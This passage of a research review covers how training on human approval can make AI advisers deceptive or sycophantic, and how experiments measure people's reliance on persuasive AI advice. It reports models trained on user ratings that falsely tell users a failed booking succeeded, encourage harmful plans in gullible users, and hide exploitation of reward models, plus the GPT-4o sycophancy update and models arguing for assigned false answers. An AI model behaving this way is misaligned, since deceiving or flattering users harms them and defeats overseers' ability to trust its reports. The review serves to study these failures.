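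Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on Chatbot Arena preferences with full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where the original had shown no gain. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain all of the original result. They did not rerun the other reading version or repeat the study with people. The programming task had a milder form of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of their critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened prompts accounted for most of the effect in that task.

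In that version, Wen and colleagues reply that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents. The point about raters is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer. The experiment still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. It is much weaker evidence that standard RLHF produces such models when they could find the correct answer. The danger is probably greatest when a model can't answer the question and the rater has no way to check its response.

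### Feedback from users

Paid raters usually judge answers to questions they didn't ask, and the model has no information about them, whereas users judge advice about their own lives, often after telling the model a good deal about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a developer trains a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

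The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, received their ratings, and was then trained to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The conversations covered therapy, booking travel, decisions about risky behaviour such as smoking, and politics.

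Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and users tended to rate the model poorly when it admitted this. Users couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted approval for it.

In those first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users independent-minded and unwilling to reward it, while a small share were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice. This would barely change an average over all users. The trained models often did no worse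 than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training, even as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings. However, the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

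The main weakness of these experiments is that no real person gave feedback. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters even if only a few users behave like the simulated ones. They also cite the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be misled in a similar way. That evidence is weaker now that Carroll, a co-author of the Williams paper, has helped show what was wrong with the training set-up in the Wen study.

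Approval may also be a smaller cause of sycophancy than these experiments suggest. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through the stages of training and concludes that it arises mainly in the first two, word prediction and the imitation of example answers. The paper adds that blaming human preferences shifts responsibility to users from developers, who benefit when sycophancy keeps people engaged. Its conclusion is compatible with the results of Williams and colleagues, whose model readily agreed with users' political views before the feedback training and did so even more afterwards.

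Training a model to have a pleasant manner can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models trained to sound warmer with their original versions. The training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the question included a statement of what the user believed.

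If an aim comes from training, it may be there without anyone knowing. Researchers often practise finding hidden aims in models built to have them, such as the one released by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. That model exploits flaws in reward models and conceals that it does so. Success with such models may not carry over to others. One method, which reads a model's internal activity, had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a deliberately corrupted model. When Wen and colleagues tried it on a model they had trained themselves, it did little better than chance.

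### Selection by usage figures

A company that updates a chatbot usually prepares several candidate versions. In an A/B test, it gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of users who still have the old one. If it releases whichever version gets better results, it selects for whatever produces those results, even though the versions may differ for unrelated reasons, such as fresher training data. Of the three advisers in the earlier table, a company that selected for how often users accept the advice would keep the one that always agrees with the user.

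An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how this can happen. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and later withdrew it. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made the update and why it released it.

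AI systems come to seek reliance partly because developers train them on approval. OpenAI, for example, added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's decision to release the update was a case of selection. Its A/B tests measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

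Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. New instructions can quickly remedy behaviour that comes from training, but the company also began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

This is better evidence about a deployed product than any simulation, since it comes from the people who trained the model. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison that removes one change at a time, so how much the user ratings contributed is uncertain. The explanation also concerns approval in general, and doesn't show how often users acted on the model's advice or whether they were worse off when they did.

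In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users eventually find out that advice was bad, but it will help less when they never do, as may happen with someone whose chatbot encouraged them to end a friendship.

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress. But sycophancy is difficult to measure. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found that replies to moral dilemmas that scored higher for "social sycophancy" also scored higher for receptiveness, a way of engaging with other people's views that helps conversations between people who disagree. Minimising the sycophancy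 score alone might therefore make a model worse at disagreeing constructively.

### Commercial incentives

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that many users regarded chatbots' sycophancy as a business decision to keep them engaged, while others saw it as a by-product of training. These beliefs are not evidence of what AI companies intended.

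Companies have an incentive to train AI systems on user approval, because ratings cost nothing to collect and satisfied users tend to use a product more. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and argues that developers have little reason to reduce this because it increases engagement. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' well-being, predicts that training on short-term approval will teach models to treat supporting a person and endorsing their beliefs as the same thing.

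OpenAI's conduct only partly fits the incentive argument. The company released the update because users liked it, but withdrew it within days, even though it had looked good on the figures that companies would care about under that argument. Flattery can look the same in conversation whether it comes from imitation, user ratings or a deliberate decision. To identify the source, an outsider would need the system prompt, the reward signals and a record of which figures the company used to decide on the launch.

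## How can such advisers be studied with human participants?

An outsider can seldom tell what goal a commercial adviser has. In an experiment, researchers can give the adviser its goal, decide at random who receives its advice, and compare people's decisions. Many of these experiments adapt a procedure that psychologists have long used to study advice between people.

### First answer, advice, final answer

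In the judge-adviser design, a participant (the "judge") answers a question alone and states how confident they are, then receives advice and gives a final answer. Knowing the first answer lets researchers distinguish advice that changed the participant's mind from advice that agreed with what they already thought.

In Jones and colleagues' version, participants answered 30 questions and marked their confidence on a slider from 0% to 100%. The researchers then selected five of those questions for participants to discuss with the adviser. Each conversation lasted up to five minutes, and participants could end it early once the adviser had sent two messages.

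In the first experiment, the opening four conversations gave the adviser a track record. They covered questions that the participant had answered very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The adviser agreed with the participant on two and disagreed on the other two. The fifth conversation tested how that record affected reliance. It covered a question about which the participant had been very unsure, and the adviser always disagreed. This left a lot of room for persuasion, so the results show what an adviser can achieve under favourable conditions, not in a typical conversation.

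Some experiments don't ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Liu and colleagues had a fifth of their quiz takers work alone and compared their accuracy with that of the people who had an adviser. This comparison measures the average effect of the advice but can't identify which people changed their minds. It does avoid a possible side effect of the judge-adviser design, where committing to an answer first may make people more reluctant to give it up.

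### Giving the adviser its goal

The simplest method is to assign the adviser an answer and tell it to persuade the participant, as in the canoe experiment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used this method with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The model argued for or against a public policy, or for one of two investment funds or food supplements. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. With some participants, the model had instructions to use a list of manipulative tactics. With others, it had the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone.

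Researchers can give human advisers the goal of being relied on by paying them when participants follow their advice. This creates a real conflict of interest. It also gives the advisers a reason to try hard, which makes it fairer to compare them with an AI system.

A third method is to train an AI adviser on a model of the participant. Researchers first record which advice people accept and fit a statistical model that predicts acceptance. They then reward the adviser whenever this simulated participant accepts its advice, and test it on real people. The adviser can choose its own answers and practise many thousands of times at little cost. But it may learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation, such as a kind of argument that the simulated participant always accepts and real people don't, so success in training is only weak evidence that real people will accept its advice.

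Researchers can also reward the adviser for approval, as in the training experiments by Williams and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues. But participants may rate advice highly without acting on it, so an experiment on reliance must also record their decisions.

### Paying advisers for a dishonest report

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) paid advisers according to what the recipients of their advice did. The recipients rolled a die in private and reported the result. The researchers paid a random tenth of the recipients according to their reports, from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six. Because the rolls were private, the researchers couldn't identify individual liars. But honest reports would average 3.5, so a group with a clearly higher average must have included some liars.

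The researchers first had 367 people write advice for the recipients. One group could earn £3 if the recipient reported a six, and the other if the recipient reported honestly. Advisers had to write at least 50 words and couldn't use numbers or mention their bonus. The researchers then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, on each group's texts so that it produced similar advice. Finally, 1,817 other people played the die game after reading one piece of advice or none.

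This table gives the average reports of participants who received no advice or who knew only that their advice was equally likely to come from a person or an AI system.

| Advice | Written by AI | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dishonesty | 4.59 | 4.58 |
| Encouraging honesty | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| None | 3.98 | 3.98 |

Advice to be dishonest therefore raised reports by about 0.6, whoever wrote it, and advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Telling people that an AI system had written the dishonest advice made no difference either, and they reported an average of 4.61. An earlier experiment, in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), had a similar result with an older model, GPT-2. It used a game in which two players earned money only if they reported the same number. The first player's average report was 4.99 after AI-written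 advice to be dishonest and 4.22 after no advice.

GPT-J imitated people who could earn a bonus when a recipient reported a six, but it received no bonus itself. The study therefore tests how such advice affects recipients, not what an AI system would write if it were pursuing the bonus. The bonus rewarded steering recipients toward reporting a six, though an adviser would also earn it if the recipient ignored the advice and happened to roll one.

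The recipients also earned more by lying, so the advice may have worked because it gave them an excuse to do what paid best. Leib and colleagues also tested advice from people who earned the same amount as the recipient. Reports were again higher than with no advice, although the difference was not statistically significant for AI-written advice whose source was undisclosed (*p* = 0.066). An adviser doesn't need a conflict of interest to encourage lying, so the die game is better evidence that advice changes behaviour than that people follow advice against their own interests.

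### The limits of assigned answers

An experiment that assigns the adviser its answers tests how well it can persuade, but not which answers it would choose in order to be relied on. If an adviser has to argue for "up" to a user who thinks "down", and the user gives in, the researchers learn that the adviser can win such an argument. Given a choice, it might have agreed with the user instead. The experiment therefore measures the damage that wrong advice can do, but not how often the adviser would give it.

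Akbulut and colleagues make a related distinction between a model's propensity to manipulate and its success in changing people's minds. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Its success in changing people's opinions didn't differ significantly between the two conditions, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion. Counting a model's tactics is therefore a poor way to predict its influence. The researchers also chose which side the model argued for, so even the 8.8% reflects only how it argued for that side.

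Assigning answers can also distort how well an adviser argues. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the human advisers had to defend an answer other than their own nearly half of the time. When they argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation, they succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally chosen that answer and 26% if they had not. An experiment with assigned answers may therefore underestimate how persuasive people are when they believe something false.

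Assigning the adviser's answers at random, though, separates the effect of an answer's truth from the effect of the question's difficulty. An adviser that chose its own answers would probably be right more often on easy questions, so comparing its right and wrong advice would mix the two effects. An experiment could use both methods, letting the adviser choose its answers for some participants and assigning them at random for others. The first group would show how the adviser's answers depend on the facts and on what the participant thinks, and the second would measure how persuasive it is.

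### Measuring reliance

Researchers measure reliance in several ways, and the same experiment can look quite different depending on which they report.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Share of all cases in which the final answer matches the advice | 67.5% for Claude in the quiz by Liu and colleagues |
| Switch rate | Share of initial disagreements in which the final answer matches the advice | 79% in the last conversation of the first experiment by Jones and colleagues |
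| Weight of advice | (final − first) / (advice − first) | 0.5 for an estimate that moves halfway to the advice |
| Reliance by correctness | Acceptance rate for correct and for incorrect advice | 85.1% and 35.4% for the human persuaders of Liu and colleagues |
| Chance baseline | (1 − *c*) / 2, where *c* is confidence in the first answer | About 40% when *c* = 0.21 |

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves a numerical estimate toward an adviser's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Suppose someone guesses that the United States Constitution was signed in 1770, hears an adviser say 1790, and settles on 1780. The estimate has moved 10 of the 20 years toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. If the adviser says 1730 and the person settles on 1750, the weight is also 0.5. The correct year is 1787, so the first adviser reduced the error from 17 years to 7, while the second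 increased it to 37. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and unstable when the two are very close.

For two-option questions, Jones and colleagues also measured how far confidence moved towards the adviser's answer. They counted confidence in the adviser's answer as positive and confidence in the other answer as negative, then subtracted the first value from the final one and halved the result. If the adviser argued for "up", a participant who went from 40% confident in "down" to 60% confident in "up" moved (60 − (−40)) / 2 = 50 points towards the adviser's answer. Unlike the switch rate, this measure includes participants who begin to doubt their answer but keep it.

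People sometimes change an answer for no particular reason, especially when they were guessing. The chance baseline estimates how often they would do so. One way to understand the formula is to imagine that a participant with confidence *c* repeats the first answer with probability *c* and otherwise tosses a coin. Half of the tosses produce the other answer, so the participant switches with probability (1 − *c*)/2. This probability ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone who has no idea. In the last conversation of the first experiment, average confidence was 21%, which gives a baseline of (1 − 0.21)/2 = 0.395, or about 40%. The actual switch rate was 79%, about twice the baseline.

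This baseline is an assumption about how people behave. Someone who is very unsure may still give the same answer nearly every time. The true baseline would then be lower, and the adviser would have had more influence than the comparison suggests. Researchers could measure the baseline directly by asking some participants the same question twice with no advice in between, which Jones and colleagues did not do.

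A single measure of reliance can hide harm, because an adviser can score higher by persuading people of wrong answers. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, participants accepted Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and a human persuader's 59.9% of the time. They accepted Claude's correct answers only 3.5 percentage points more often than the human persuaders' correct answers, but accepted its incorrect answers 10.3 points more often than theirs. Because the researchers assigned correct and incorrect answers about equally often, roughly three-quarters of Claude's lead came from incorrect answers.

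An overall accuracy figure can be just as misleading. Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the correct answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for the wrong one. Across both kinds of advice, they were correct about 69% of the time, compared with about 70% for those who worked alone, so the overall figure hides both effects. Researchers therefore need to report acceptance and accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

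### Ruling out other explanations

Measuring whether an adviser makes people more or less accurate requires questions with known answers. Jones and colleagues tested their questions on 90 students, who got 47% right on average, so most people had room to improve or get worse. Akbulut and colleagues used policy debates, where researchers can measure whether people changed their minds but not whether their accuracy changed.

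The choice of comparison group also matters. A group without advice shows whether people would have reached the same decision anyway. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their comparison group written cards that favoured one side, so their results show how persuasive a conversation was relative to the cards, not relative to no advice. In the health experiments, the cards took the form of reviews by other users and were unusually effective. Gemini with only a hidden goal was less likely than these cards to strengthen people's existing preferences, but it may still have influenced people.

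Researchers can measure how much an adviser's arguments add by giving some participants only a recommendation. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some participants a single message stating which answer was correct, with no explanation and no chance to reply. These messages persuaded 17% of people, compared with 42% for the conversations, so people were not merely deferring to anything an AI system recommended.

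Researchers also have to separate the adviser's track record from the truth of its current advice. If people reject the fourth answer of an adviser that is always wrong, they may have learned to distrust it, or they may have noticed that this answer is implausible. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore made the adviser's last answer correct for a random half of the participants, whatever its record.

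They later tested whether a good track record increases reliance by comparing the last conversation with the first, but this did not separate the effect of the record from the effect of the answers being true or false. About 80% of the adviser's answers were true in the first conversations they used, and only half were true in the last. The adviser therefore had a weaker case to make in the last conversation, which could have cancelled out any benefit from its good record. This planned comparison found no significant increase in reliance, but a fairer one, which they made afterwards, suggested that AI advisers did benefit from a good record.

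Researchers should also assign feedback at random. The first two experiments by Jones and colleagues were nearly identical, except that only participants in the first learned the correct answers. The experiments ran at different times, so the two groups of students might have differed in other ways. The third experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning who received feedback.

Paying participants for correct answers gives them a reason to think about the advice instead of agreeing just to end the conversation. Liu and colleagues paid for accuracy, while Jones and colleagues did not and list this as a limitation. The two studies used different questions, models and instructions, so comparing them can't show how much the payment matters. Researchers could measure this by offering the payment to a random half of participants. Akbulut and colleagues instead used money to test whether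 people would act on their new opinions, for example by letting them donate part of a $3 bonus to a group that shared their final view on the policy.

Finally, researchers have to check that the adviser did what they told it to do. Jones and colleagues found that the language models gave up their assigned answer in 4.0% of conversations. In a separate check, the models failed to argue for it properly in 3.5% of conversations, mostly ones not counted as concessions. Nearly all the concessions came when the model was defending a wrong answer, and almost half came from one question. In that question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the model had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9.

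These lapses can make true answers look more persuasive than they are, because an adviser that abandons a wrong answer rarely persuades anyone of it. Excluding the affected conversations doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the model may have conceded to participants who argued well and would probably have resisted a more stubborn adviser too. It is safest to report results with and without these conversations, as Jones and colleagues do.

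### Deceiving participants

Researchers who want to find out whether people notice an adviser's hidden goal can't reveal it beforehand. Jones and colleagues told participants that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct, but not that it had instructions to argue for particular answers. Participants had consented to a study that involved some deception. Afterwards, the researchers explained what the adviser was and gave them the correct answers to all the questions they had seen. An ethics board approved the procedure.

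Debriefing is especially important when the false information could affect people's health or finances. Akbulut and colleagues invented charities, investment funds and food supplements, and forbade participants to leave the browser window so that they couldn't look these up. At the end, participants had to watch a video, read an explanation and take a quiz to check their understanding. The researchers consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they measured minor decisions, such as whether to give up part of a bonus. Ethical experiments of this kind therefore can't show directly whether people would follow advice that leads to a serious loss.

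Experimental economists object to deception for other reasons, and some of their journals reject any study that tells participants something untrue, according to a draft blog post, *The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025). They worry that participants who suspect a trick will behave differently, which makes the results hard to interpret, and that those who discover they were deceived will be less trusting in later experiments. The second concern matters more now that many researchers recruit from the same online pools, whose members take part in study after study.

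Collins distinguishes between withholding information, which most experiments have to do, and stating falsehoods. He gives examples of falsehoods from research on AI advice. In one experiment, the "AI" was a set of answers the researchers prepared, 75% of them correct. In another, the researchers told participants that a system was 85% accurate, although it was right only 70.8% of the time on its training data.

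The objection is especially relevant to research on deceptive advisers because distrust is part of what these studies measure. A participant who rejects an answer may have noticed the adviser's deception or may have expected a trick from the experimenters. The consent form and the warning in the study by Jones and colleagues could have encouraged this suspicion. If so, people might rely on a similar adviser even more outside the laboratory. But Collins gives no measurements of how much deception changes participants' behaviour, so the size of the problem is unclear.

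An adviser can lie to participants without the experimenters lying, if the experimenters describe the situation truthfully. Liu and colleagues truthfully told quiz takers that their partner could be a person or an AI system and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They didn't say which questions the partner would try to get the quiz takers to answer wrongly, but withholding that information isn't lying.

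Leib and colleagues avoided deceiving participants by using text that GPT-J had really produced and by keeping their promises about pay. They had promised to pay some advisers according to whether the recipient lied, but they could not check this when the recipient rolled a die in private. So they had four participants report a roll that appeared on a computer screen, where the researchers could see it, and paid the four advisers whose texts those participants had read.

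A similar approach could work for advisers with hidden goals. Researchers could tell everyone that some advisers earn points when the participant is right and others when the participant follows their advice, then assign the advisers at random without saying who has which. Participants would know how the experiment works but would still have to work out whom to trust. They would be more alert than most users of a commercial product, who may never have considered that an adviser could have such a goal. The experiment would therefore be better for testing whether people can identify a reliance-seeking adviser when they are looking for one than for estimating how often they rely on one in everyday use.

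## Do people stop following an adviser that is always wrong?

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, whether people stopped following an adviser that kept giving wrong answers depended mainly on whether the researchers told them the correct answers. Each participant received advice on four questions from an adviser that was right every time, half the time or never. On a fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

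The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university (123, 128 and 420 students) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The fourth used 386 adults recruited online and a newer model, GPT-5. Of these adults, 123 gave advice, so that the researchers could compare people with AI, and the other 263 received advice. The researchers registered their hypotheses publicly before analysing the data, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results.

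This table shows how often participants' final answer to the last question matched the adviser's. "Confidence" is how sure they had been, on average, of their first answer. In the third experiment, the adviser's last answer was always wrong, and in the others it was right for about half of the participants. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not test.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Confidence | Right on all four | Right on two | Right on none |
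|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, bare recommendation | Yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, bare recommendation | No | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, person | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

### Learning from feedback

In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, 61% of those whose adviser had always been wrong still followed it. This was much lower than the rate among those whose adviser had always been right, but well above the chance baseline of about 40%.

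This adviser had been losing influence until then. It persuaded 56% of the participants it disagreed with in the first conversation, but only 35% in the fourth. Participants had felt very unsure about the last question, whereas their confidence on the earlier ones averaged 91%. They seem to have learned to keep answers they felt sure of, but not to ignore the adviser when they had little idea themselves.

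Following the adviser at that point barely changed participants' accuracy on average. On the last question, it went from 51% before the conversations to 47% after them. A participant who is almost guessing is no less likely to be right after switching to an answer that is right half the time. But participants' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, although they were no more likely to be right.

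A good record made participants very likely to accept a wrong answer. Twenty-four participants heard their adviser argue for a wrong answer after it had been right four times, and 96% of them accepted it.

### Without feedback

In the second experiment, which left out the feedback, people followed an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four as often as one that had been right every time. Their conversations averaged only about six messages, and people might have examined the advice more closely if money or health had been at stake.

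The third experiment assigned feedback at random and made persuasion harder by ending with the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, the adviser that had always been right talked 67% of people out of their correct answer, and the one that had always been wrong talked 21% out of it. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the adviser that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.35).

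After seeing the same adviser fail four times, 21% of these participants still gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Jones and colleagues point out that this is not significantly above the chance baseline. But the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.067), and the baseline is only about 3%, because people who are 95% sure of an answer rarely change it by accident. The result therefore does not show that the adviser had lost all influence.

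Feedback is rarely this prompt and clear. Someone who takes advice about a diet or a career may wait years for the result, which will also depend on many other things. Advice about a quarrel between friends may never prove right or wrong.

The evidence is also stronger for people who receive feedback than for people who don't. In the fourth experiment, participants had an average age of 37 and all received feedback, and they responded to the AI adviser's record. Only students at one university have taken part in the version without feedback.

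### What people noticed anyway

Participants in the second experiment were less likely to follow bad advice than good advice. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, the one that was always right persuaded 83% and the one that was always wrong persuaded 53%. The difference appeared in the first conversation, before either adviser had a record, so participants were probably reacting to the answers themselves rather than to the adviser.

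By the last conversation, participants who had resisted several false answers were as easy to persuade as those who had accepted several true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. When asked afterwards how often the adviser had said incorrect things, participants gave the always-wrong adviser 4.0 on a seven-point scale and the always-right one 3.0. They were somewhat aware of the difference, but this awareness was too weak or came too late to affect their decisions.

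Earlier research on human advisers was more encouraging. As Jones and colleagues describe it, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to guess the year of historical events and gave them an adviser's estimate and range. Participants came to favour the better advisers without learning the correct dates. Yaniv and Kleinberger thought participants might have used three clues. A very wide range shows that the adviser is unsure, and an absurd estimate, such as 1450 for the American Constitution, shows ignorance. A good estimate may remind people of something they half knew.

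Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) likewise found that people could tell better advisers from worse ones without feedback. Participants trusted advisers who confidently agreed with them. This works as long as what a participant and an adviser agree on is mostly true.

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why their own participants did worse. People learn less about an adviser from a choice between two options than from a date, and an adviser that can argue its case can make an implausible answer sound reasonable. The researchers had also made every adviser agree with the participant in exactly two of the first four conversations.

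In the experiment, both kinds of adviser agreed with the user equally often. That balance probably matters a great deal, because it removed the most useful clue for telling them apart. Without it, a user who is right about 90% of the things they feel sure of would agree with an always-right adviser on 90% of those things and with an always-wrong one on only 10%, so they could tell which was which after a few questions.

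The clue would have been weak even without the balancing, because the researchers had chosen questions that mislead people. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The findings without feedback therefore apply best to subjects in which people's confidence is a poor guide to the truth. Users would catch an adviser much more easily if it was also wrong about their job or home town.

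### Recommendations without arguments

Jones and colleagues expected an adviser's record to matter less for the single-message recommendations in their third experiment than for conversations, because conversations offer more chances to build trust. With feedback, a perfect record raised acceptance from 6% to 25% for single messages and from 21% to 67% for conversations.

Whether the adviser's record mattered more in conversations than in messages depends on how the effect is measured. The record made a difference of 46 percentage points in conversations and 19 in messages. The researchers' main test used odds instead. A perfect record multiplied the adviser's odds by about 8 in conversations and about 5 in messages, and the test found no significant difference between these effects. A secondary test, based on how far people's confidence moved, found a barely significant difference (*p* =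 0.049).

The researchers conclude that people may treat an AI adviser much as they treat a barometer, learning how often it is right and following it accordingly, without forming anything like a personal relationship. Arguments then make any given answer more convincing, whatever the adviser's record. This conclusion is reasonable for five short exchanges in one session, which give a relationship little time to develop. The evidence for it is much weaker for someone who has talked to the same assistant every day for a year.

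### Human advisers

The barometer comparison fits human advisers less well. In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly paired participants as adviser and recipient, and told the adviser which answer to defend. Recipients didn't know whether they were talking to a person or to GPT-5. They ended on the AI's answer 83% of the time and on the human adviser's 65%, including conversations in which the two already agreed. When they disagreed in the first conversation, the figures were 83% and 50%.

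Being right all four times instead of twice raised the AI's success in the last conversation from 55% to 90%. For human advisers it made no significant difference (45% and 51%), although their record was equally informative. Recipients may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person. The human advisers may also have explained correct answers so badly that they got little credit for them. When defending a true answer, they made false statements (for example, that Mount Everest is less than a mile high) in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI.

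The human advisers were untrained strangers defending positions they hadn't chosen, so the comparison doesn't show that people would prefer GPT-5 to a doctor or an accountant. Assignment wasn't fully random, because participants who couldn't find a human partner within three minutes talked to the AI instead, although leaving them out didn't change the main results. No human adviser was always wrong, so the experiment can't show whether people would abandon a person who was always wrong sooner than they abandon an AI.

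Of the people who talked to GPT-5, 94% correctly judged that it was an AI, perhaps because its messages were about four times as long as the human ones. Their willingness to follow it therefore didn't depend on mistaking it for a person.

### Does trust start high?

In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants followed the adviser readily from the first conversation and relied on it less when feedback exposed its errors. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the adviser more as it proved itself. They conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and then lose it.

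The experiments measured reliance, however, and people may follow an adviser they don't especially trust if its argument seems good. Bare recommendations help to separate the effect of trust from that of argument. When feedback was to follow, they persuaded about 30% of the people who disagreed with them on the first question, while conversations persuaded 61% to 74%. Initial trust in an AI's word might account for the 30%, but most of the early success in conversation seems to come from the arguments.

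The evidence that people don't gain trust is weaker than the evidence that they lose it. An adviser that persuades 83% of people in its first conversation has little room to improve. In the fairer comparison the researchers made afterwards, a perfect record raised GPT-5's success from 74% to 90%, but the gain was only marginally significant when they used a larger set of first conversations.

The third experiment also suggests that a good record can increase reliance once people can confirm it. An adviser that had been right four times talked 67% of people who had received feedback out of a correct answer, but only 38% of those who had not. With roughly 50 people in each group, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the researchers don't report a separate test of it. Feedback therefore made people more vulnerable to an adviser that had been right until then, even though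 it protected them from one that was always wrong.

### When a true answer is more persuasive

If false answers were harder to defend, users would have some protection even without feedback. Researchers call the difference in success between true and false answers a truth advantage. Jones and colleagues found none in the last conversations of their first two experiments, where people were very unsure of their own answers. In the first experiment, the adviser did slightly better with false answers (82%) than with true ones (76%), but the difference was not significant.

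Advisers' true answers were more persuasive than their false ones when people were confident in their own first answer. The researchers combined 677 disagreements with AI advisers from all four experiments, using only conversations in which the truth of the answer was independent of the adviser's record. A true answer was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than a false one for participants who were 50% confident in their first answer, but about 17 points more persuasive for those who were 90% confident.

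Nearly all of that gap came from people who were right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the adviser's predicted success against them fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who were wrong to begin with, it fell only from 83% to 77%. This is probably because people whose confidence rests on real knowledge can argue back, while people who are confident in a mistake have less to argue with once someone explains the right answer.

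The researchers did not assign confidence at random, so it may reflect something else, such as how well a person understands the subject. But they did find that true answers persuaded more people than false ones only when the adviser argued for them. During the first four questions of the third experiment, among participants without feedback, AI advisers persuaded 81% of people when defending true answers and 48% when defending false ones. For recommendations without arguments, the figures were 25% and 32%. If people had found the false answers less plausible from the start, they should have rejected them more often in both cases. It seems that people noticed the weakness of a false answer through the conversation.

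A less hopeful explanation is that a language model argues better for a true answer because its training would usually have led it to give that answer anyway, not because the answer is true. If so, the advantage would disappear on questions where the model's own answer is wrong, including any where a developer had trained it to treat a false claim as true.

In the last conversation, human advisers were more successful with true answers (65%) than with false ones (33%). Across all their conversations, they defended true answers about equally well whether they had first got the question right (55%) or wrong (57%). An argument for the truth can therefore succeed even when the person making it initially believed the opposite. AI advisers had a smaller gap between true answers (78%) and false ones (63%) in the last conversation, and it fell just short of significance. The difference between human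 and AI advisers was not significant either, so it's too early to say that AI defends falsehoods better than people do.

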